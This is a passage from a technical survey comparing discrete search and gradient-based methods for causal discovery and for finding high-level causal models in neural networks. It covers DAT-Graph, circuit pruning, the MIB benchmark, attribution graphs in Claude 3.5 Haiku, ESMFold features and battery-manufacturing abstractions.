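Results on more realistic data don't consistently favour either kind of method. On the protein data, where the accepted graph has 17 arrows, DAGMA's average SHD was 11.7 and FLOP's was 12.6, so both made many errors. On a simulation of a manufacturing process with 98 variables and 485 arrows, DAGMA's SHD was above 550, so an empty graph would have been more accurate.

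A newer paper, *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024), addresses the sensitivity to scale by proving that rescaling Gaussian data does not change which graph has the best likelihood score. It also shows that, with a suitable sparsity penalty, the best solutions are the sparsest graphs consistent with the data. These theorems describe the best solutions, while the experiments by Ng and colleagues show how far from them gradient descent can end up.

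Many high-level variables are discrete, such as whether two objects match. *Differentiable Structure Learning and Causal Discovery for General Binary Data* (2025) reports that only a handful of studies have extended gradient methods to discrete data, usually by assuming a particular form for the mechanisms.

### Using gradients to test one pair of variables

Gradient descent can also replace one computationally intensive step in a discrete method. Methods such as PC decide whether two variables are adjacent (joined directly by an arrow) by looking for a separating set. This is a set of other variables such that knowing the values of those variables makes the original two independent. In the noisy version of our arithmetic example, a and O are correlated, but knowing S makes them independent, so no arrow joins them directly.

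With 30 other variables, there are about a billion possible separating sets. Amin and Wilson (2024), in *Scalable and Flexible Causal Discovery with an Efficient Test for Adjacency*, avoid testing each one. Their differentiable adjacency test gives every other variable Z a dial ψ between 0 and 1 and mixes the variable with random noise N:

$$\tilde Z = \psi Z + (1-\psi)N$$

The test mixes each variable with noise according to a parameter ψ, using the variable unchanged at ψ = 1 and only noise at ψ = 0. To test whether X and Y are adjacent, one neural network predicts X from the mixed variables, and another is trained to improve the prediction by also using Y. Gradient descent adjusts the ψ values to make that improvement as small as possible. If Y ends up adding nothing, the variables with ψ = 1 form a separating set, and X and Y are not adjacent.

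For a and O, the dial for S should move towards 1. Amin and Wilson proved that, with suitable noise, the continuous problem has the same answer as the search through sets. Gradient descent may still miss that answer, because finding a separating set is NP-hard even for Gaussian data.

The full method, DAT-Graph, first rules out pairs of variables that don't help to predict each other, then tests the rest. It learned graphs with 1,000 variables in about four and a half hours, compared with 25 minutes for SDCD. The two were about equally accurate on smaller graphs, and DAT-Graph was more accurate on the largest. DAT-Graph benefited more from sparse graphs, while SDCD did better on dense ones. DAT-Graph identified adjacent variables well but made more mistakes about the direction of the arrows.

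### Greedy and gradient-based pruning of circuits

A similar choice arises when researchers look for circuits in a network. ACDC, short for automatic circuit discovery, removes connections greedily. Working backwards from the output, it replaces the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from a different prompt, and permanently removes the connection if the network's output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Edge pruning instead gives every connection a weight between 0 and 1, trains all the weights together with a penalty on the number of connections kept, and rounds each weight to 0 or 1 at the end.

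ACDC and edge pruning can give different results when two connections cancel each other out. Suppose one connection adds 3 to the output score, another subtracts 3, and the threshold is 1. ACDC keeps both, because removing either one changes the score by 3. Edge pruning can remove both without changing the score by shrinking their weights together, so that their effects cancel at every step.

Redundant connections are difficult for both methods. If two connections each suffice to produce the answer, ACDC removes whichever it reaches first, and a penalty on the number of connections also pushes edge pruning to drop one. The resulting circuit reproduces the output but does not show that the network had a backup.

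The results from causal discovery do not predict whether discrete search or end-to-end optimisation finds better circuits. Both approaches judge a circuit by the network's output, so the variances of the activations don't give them an order to exploit. Neither has to rule out cycles, since the connections already run from earlier layers to later ones.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network, not a high-level model, because its variables are still the network's own components. A circuit for (a + b) × c might show which components pass information to which others without showing that those components together carry a + b.

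### How the two approaches compare

| | Discrete search | Gradient-based optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per candidate | Very low for linear scores, high if each candidate needs new training | No separate cost, since one run trains all the arrows, but it may need several starts |
| Local optima | Common, though restarts and larger moves help | Common, especially with unequal noise, and more data may not help |
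| Sensitivity to scale | None with the Gaussian BIC, high with squared error | High with squared error, avoidable with a likelihood score |
| Constraints | Exact, because the search can refuse any forbidden arrow | Exact for single arrows, but ruling out cycles usually takes a penalty and a final cut-off |
| Named variables | Needed | Needed in these comparisons, though UCAD learns unnamed factors |
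| Readability | Every step gives a complete graph | Arrows become clear only at the end, and neural mechanisms are hard to read |

### Which findings carry over to neural networks

Causal direction is largely not a problem in a neural network, because the order of the layers determines it for variables in different layers. Ordering those variables by variance then adds no information about direction. Scale can still distort the result, because a squared-error objective gives more weight to activations that vary a lot.

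A fixed order helps even more if the score is a sum with one term per variable, because the analyst can then choose each variable's parents separately. For five variables, the analyst scores 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 sets of parents instead of 1,024 graphs. This works for BIC but not for IIA, which isn't a sum of this kind.

Neural networks are easy to intervene on, which favours methods that can use interventions, such as SDCD and DAT-Graph. Nazaret and colleagues added 500 observations for every variable they intervened on. Such data are easier and cheaper to collect from a network than from cells. However, these interventions set one measured variable at a time, and a high-level variable may be spread over many neurons.

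FLOP would not be as fast here, because every new position would need a new alignment. One sweep through a high-level model with five variables tries 5 × 4 = 20 positions, which would take 30 GPU-hours at 1.5 GPU-hours each. That is practical for a small model, but an analyst would have time for few restarts, and much of FLOP's accuracy came from restarts.

Local optima are likely to remain a problem for gradient methods, as they probably were for UCAD. Fixing the order of the layers removes the penalty on cycles between individual variables but does not make the rest of the objective convex.

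### Combining search and optimisation

Several of these studies found that the two approaches work better together. Starting GOLEM from the FGES graph let it escape poor local optima, although the result was no better than FGES alone. Combining them makes more sense when the mechanisms are non-linear, since a quick discrete search could supply a rough graph and gradient descent could then fit the mechanisms that the search can't handle.

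Amin and Wilson combined two methods, using DAT-Graph to decide which variables were adjacent and SDCD to choose the directions of the edges. On graphs with 200 variables and an average of two parents each, the average structural Hamming distance (SHD, where lower is better) was 112 for SDCD, 45 for DAT-Graph and 29 for the combination. On gene activity data from cancer cells, restricting SDCD to the pairs that DAT-Graph had found also improved its predictions of the effects of unseen interventions.

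Directions are the easier part in a neural network, so this division would gain less there. A more useful division would use gradient descent to find the alignment and a discrete search to change the high-level model. Li and colleagues' method already works this way, except that a person edits the high-level model between runs of DAS.

An analyst could also begin with continuous optimisation, using a method like UCAD to propose a few factors and a rough graph. A discrete search could then add or remove one arrow at a time and score each version with interchange interventions. Starting from a small set of candidates would help when each one takes hours to test. The analyst would have to add the network's output before the search, because UCAD's model of the divisibility networks left it out.

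## Where high-level models are known in practice

Nobody needs to search for a high-level model if somebody already has one. How often that happens depends on the task and on what counts as knowing the model. People often know a procedure that solves a task without knowing whether a network follows it.

### Tasks with a procedure that people can write down

Researchers often choose tasks for which they can easily write a causal model, such as the price-tagging and divisibility tasks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, collected several of these into a public test of interpretability methods, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In one part of it, entrants receive a causal model and have to locate its variables in a language model. Five tasks come with a causal model:

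| Task | Example | Variables to locate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four options | Position of the right option; its letter |
| School science (ARC Easy) | Exam questions with four options | Position of the right option; its letter |
| Two-digit addition | 17 + 25 | The carry |
| Facts about cities (RAVEL) | "Paris is on the continent of" | Country; continent; language |
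| Completing a sentence with a name | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Position and identity of the repeated name |

The benchmark's team wrote these models as hypotheses about the networks, and some of the models leave out the hardest part of the task. The multiple-choice model, for example, finds the right option with a lookup table from questions to positions. An analyst can use this model to test whether the network first selects a position and then retrieves the letter, but not to learn how the network determines which option is right.

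Suppose the base question has options labelled A to D and the fourth is right, while the source question has options labelled P to S and the second is right. Swapping in the source's position should make the network answer B, which is wrong for both questions. Swapping in the source's letter should make it answer Q.

For the sentence task, part of the mechanism in the high-level model came from inspecting the network. Wang and colleagues found four attention heads in GPT-2 small that carry information about the repeated name. Mueller and colleagues later repeated those experiments and fitted a linear formula to the results.

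#### How well current methods locate the variables

Mueller and colleagues tested DAS and several other methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) later reported on a competition that used the benchmark. Only one team entered this part of the competition, with two extensions of DAS that add non-linear functions. The table gives the percentage IIA at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B. "Whole vector" means swapping all the activations at a site without looking for a subspace.

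| Variable | Whole vector | DAS | Best later entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: letter | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice: position | 68 | 91 | 94 |
| School science: letter | 100 | 99 | – |
| School science: position | 72 | 84 | – |
| Addition: carry | 45 | 65 | 65 |
| City: continent | 62 | 83 | 89 |
| City: country | 53 | 64 | 79 |
| City: language | 57 | 70 | 79 |

The perfect scores for the letter mean little because the letter is the answer itself. The position is a better test, and DAS does well on it.

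The scores for cities are weaker than they look, because in half of the tests the swap should leave the answer unchanged. A swap with no effect would therefore score about 50%. A score of 70% for language could mean that all of those swaps succeeded but only 40% of the swaps that should change the answer did. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with the same network, where their subspace separated only a few large groups of languages.

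The carry in addition is the clearest failure. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, copying the source's carry of 0 into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32, but no method did this reliably. Mueller and colleagues saw only faint signs of success in Llama and judged the results for Gemma-2-2B to be no better than chance. They suggest that these networks may have no carry variable or may store it non-linearly. MIPS did find a carry in a small network that had learned to add binary numbers, so whether the addition method taught in schools is the right model appears to depend on the network.

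Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods can find variables that are not in the network, for the reasons Sutter and colleagues gave. They want further checks before anyone treats the later gains as real.

The benchmark also shows that analysts get worse results when they have no causal model to guide feature learning. Sparse autoencoders, unlike DAS, learn their features without one, and Mueller and colleagues used the causal model only to choose among those features. This method scored 65% for the position in the multiple-choice task, compared with 91% for DAS, and was generally no better than choosing among individual neurons.

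The benchmark tests entrants' alignments on a private set of questions, which for the sentence task include names and objects missing from the public data. The causal models therefore predict the effects of swaps on new inputs. However, the benchmark keeps only questions that the network answers correctly, so success does not show that the models can predict the network's mistakes.

Researchers can be sure which high-level model of a network is correct only if they build it in. Mueller and colleagues trained a separate network to use a circuit they had chosen for completing sentences, then tested whether circuit-finding methods could recover the circuit's connections. The best method scored 0.81 on AUROC, the probability that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it. Guessing would score about 0.5.

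### Behaviour that people describe after inspecting the network

Most tasks a language model performs have no agreed procedure, so nobody can say in advance which variables a network uses to write a rhyming couplet, for example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku before describing how it works. They used attribution graphs, which show how the network's features influence one another and the output on one prompt.

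Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one:

1. Train a second network to imitate the parts of the language model that process each token separately. Its units are features, only a few of which are active at once. The version for Claude had 30 million.
2. Run the language model on a prompt and freeze its attention patterns, the weights that its attention heads compute. Add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the imitation and the original. The combined system now gives exactly the original's output on this prompt.
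3. Calculate the influence of each active feature on later ones.
4. Remove the nodes and connections that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.
5. Group related features by hand and name the groups.
6. Strengthen or suppress those groups in the original network, and check that the effects match the graph.

The influence in step 3 is

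$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is the activity of the earlier feature s and w is the strength of its connection to the later feature t. Because step 2 freezes the attention patterns, these influences simply add up to the total input of t.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The graph had a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

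#### How often this works and what it leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, although they find this hard to quantify. Their published examples are all successes, and they say that even in these cases the description covers only a small fraction of what the network does.

One reason is that the attention patterns are frozen, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the network moved it. The error nodes have no interpretation, and the grouping in step 5 depends on the analyst's judgement. The imitation is also imperfect. In an 18-layer test network, the largest version without error nodes chose the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts. The prompts were not a random sample, because Ameisen and colleagues had left out those that the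 network got wrong or answered with high confidence.

The estimate dates from March 2025 and concerns a network released in 2024, so it may not hold for newer tools. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of tools for building such graphs for popular open-weight models, but it still describes the graphs as only partly revealing the steps behind an output.

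#### From one prompt to a whole task

An attribution graph is not yet a high-level model in the sense that DAS requires. A causal model for the question about capitals could have two rules:

- State = the state that contains City
- Output = the capital of State

These rules cover every American city, but the Dallas graph has no State variable, only a group of Texas features that can be more or less active. The analyst has to build another graph for Oakland, and its connection strengths may differ because they depend on that prompt's attention patterns.

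To turn the graphs into a model, an analyst has to recognise Texas and California as two values of the same variable, write the rules, and test them on many cities. One city from each of the 50 states gives 50 × 49 = 2,450 swaps between different states, but Lindsey and colleagues tried only a handful of replacements. They also chose how strongly to activate the new features, and features for places that are not American states sometimes had to be activated more strongly. An interchange intervention would be a stricter test because the analyst doesn't choose the activation strength.

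Ameisen and colleagues also studied global weights, their term for the connections that apply across many prompts. These were often harder to interpret than the graphs for single prompts, because they include connections between features that have little to do with each other in practice. The team still used them to explain how a network adds small numbers, though people could have proposed a model for that task without them.

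### Networks trained on scientific problems

Saulus and colleagues gave protein folding as an example of a task for which experts cannot list candidate models. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and networks such as ESMFold predict the shape from the sequence. Biochemists know many facts that should matter, for example that two cysteines (a type of amino acid) can form a bond that holds the chain together. They can therefore name some likely variables, but they have no procedure for working out a whole shape by hand.

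Early studies looked at single features. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changed one feature at a time in ESMFold's input sequence data and left the part of the network that does the folding for future work. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) looked for features that could steer the output of networks trained on antibodies.

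In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced the connections between features inside ESMFold's folding trunk, a stack of 48 blocks that turns information about a protein's sequence into information about its shape. The trunk keeps one set of activations for each amino acid and another for each pair. The team trained sparse autoencoders at five of the blocks and used a language model to name the resulting 8,567 features from descriptions of where they were active.

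They then measured how much each earlier feature contributes to each later one:

$$E_{ij} = z_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_j(\alpha z)}{\partial z_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here z contains the activities of the earlier features, and z_j is the activity of the later feature. The integral averages the slope of z_j with respect to z_i as all the earlier features rise together from zero to their actual values. Multiplying by z_i gives the contribution of feature i.

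Adding the trunk's features to the sequence data raised a simple classifier's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.95 at predicting which amino acids touch. The features added almost nothing for predicting properties of single amino acids, such as whether one is buried inside the protein.

Liu and colleagues report that known biochemistry supports about 73% of the connections. One supported connection runs from a feature for the amino acid glycine to a feature for contacts that involve glycine. One rejected connection runs from a feature for glycine and histidine to a feature for bonds between cysteines, which neither glycine nor histidine can form.

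Agreement with biochemistry is a poor test of whether a connection is real. The test would reject any relationship that ESMFold had learned but nobody knew about. It is also easy to find a plausible explanation for a connection between two loosely described features. For example, one could justify a link from leucine to contacts between distant parts of the chain on the grounds that leucine tends to be buried and buried amino acids tend to be close together.

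The interventions are better evidence because they don't depend on what biochemists already know. Switching off an earlier feature changed its later partner 1.42 times as much as a control change of the same size did. This result supports the arrows but doesn't give a rule for calculating one feature from another.

Liu and colleagues also made predictions for proteins that they had not used to fit their predictor. The features in the last block explained 60% of the variation in how accurately ESMFold placed each amino acid, and 84% of the variation in its confidence. A feature for bonded cysteines also flagged 1,121 cysteines in proteins without labels for these bonds, and 594 of them had a possible partner close enough to bond in the predicted shape. These results could help people spot unreliable ESMFold predictions, but they don't show that the circuit is right, because they use the activity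 of features and not the connections between them.

### Systems that already have models at two levels

In science and engineering, two groups sometimes study the same system at different levels of detail, so both a low-level and a high-level model exist before anyone tries to connect them. Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, used battery-manufacturing data from a French and a British laboratory. Both laboratories had studied how the gap in a coating machine affects the mass loading, which is the amount of material on an electrode.

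The British data had six gap settings and measurements at many points on the electrode, which the team averaged into two values. The French data had three usable settings and one measurement. The variables and arrows were clear in both cases, since the gap affects the loading and not the other way round. The team did not know the mechanisms, so it estimated them from how often each loading occurred at each setting.

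The team also knew which variables corresponded. They only had to learn which values did, such as which French setting best matches a British gap of 110 micrometres. With five levels of loading, there were about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible translations. They used gradient descent to reduce the disagreement between two routes:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(\alpha_{\mathrm{load}}\,\mu,\;\; \nu\,\alpha_{\mathrm{gap}}\big)$$

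The matrices μ and ν give the probability of each loading at each gap in the British and French models, respectively. The matrices α translate British values into French ones, and D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. The first route sets the gap in the British model and translates the resulting loading. The second translates the gap and then uses the French model to get the loading. A penalty ensures that every French value has at least one British counterpart. Without it, training could make the routes agree by translating everything into the same value.

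The translation let the French group use British data. The team predicted the loading at a French setting they had left out of the training data. Adding the translated British data reduced the mean squared error from 1.86 to 0.22. In a harder test, which left that setting out of both data sets, the error was 1.22, although the test data differed.

These results come from only 64 French and 239 British samples, and the errors varied widely between settings. The large improvement also depends partly on values that the team extrapolated from the British laboratory's other data, because the laboratory had not measured the gaps of 75 and 200 micrometres that the comparison needed.

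Even when both graphs are known, more than one translation between them may fit. Zennaro and colleagues note that shuffling the gap values and then shuffling the loading values to match could fit almost as well. They preferred the version that matches equal gaps because the numbers have a physical meaning. Neural network activations have no units that could settle such a choice.

*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) reused the battery example and again had to infer the mechanisms from data, this time by taking the known arrows and fitting linear formulas for them.

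### What people know before they start

| Application | Variables | Arrows | Mechanisms | Interventions | Use on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to use a chosen circuit | Known | Known | Partly or fully chosen in advance | Any activation | Tests whether methods recover the circuit |
| Benchmark task | Proposed by people | Proposed by people | Proposed, with some steps left as lookup tables | Any activation | Predicts the effects of swaps on unseen prompts |
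| Ordinary language-model behaviour | Found by inspection | Found for one prompt at a time | Rarely written as general rules | Any activation | Changes answers on a few related prompts |
| Protein-folding network | Some suggested by biochemistry | Mostly found by inspection | Unknown | Any activation | Features predict accuracy on unseen proteins |
| Battery manufacturing | Known | Known | Estimated from data | Machine settings, at a cost | Predicts loading at a setting left out of the French data |

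Systems whose high-level model is known are not always easy to experiment on. The battery researchers knew the variables and arrows of their causal model but had few experiments to learn from. Researchers studying ESMFold can change any activation as often as they like, but they have to find out which combinations are worth changing.

### Whether a small model exists at all

When nobody has found a high-level model of a network, a good one may still exist, or the network's computation may have no short description. The evidence often fits both possibilities. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they suggest that their tools may have missed the features or that Claude may not always plan ahead.

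Whether a small model exists also depends on what we mean by small. Every network has a trivial model that does the whole calculation in one step. The model for state capitals has a very small graph, but its second rule is a list of 50 capitals that no formula can replace.

Some behaviour has no short description. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each answer was set by a coin toss. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of answers but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one list in a thousand has a description that short. For nearly all of these networks, the best model is a table about as long as the list, and a better search would not find a much shorter one.

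Real tasks have more structure than coin tosses, so this argument does not settle what happens in a language model. Failed searches do not settle it either. If Llama has no carry variable, for example, it could still add numbers by some other short method.

It would help to measure how quickly a description grows as it covers more of the network's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues found that their imitation network matched the original more often when it had more features, so some of the mismatch was due to their tools. But the imitation used up to 10 million features for an 18-layer network, so it was no longer a small model. Pîslar and colleagues' measure of strength could be used to track this growth for causal models. If a few models cover most inputs, a compact description exists, but if each new model covers only a few more inputs, the description is turning into a lookup table.

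ESMFold's accuracy shows that a very large network can calculate how proteins fold, but it doesn't show that a short version of the calculation exists. Liu and colleagues grouped their features into 46 concepts, few enough for a person to read. To show that these concepts form a small model, researchers would have to write rules connecting them and check whether the rules predict how an intervention changes the shape.
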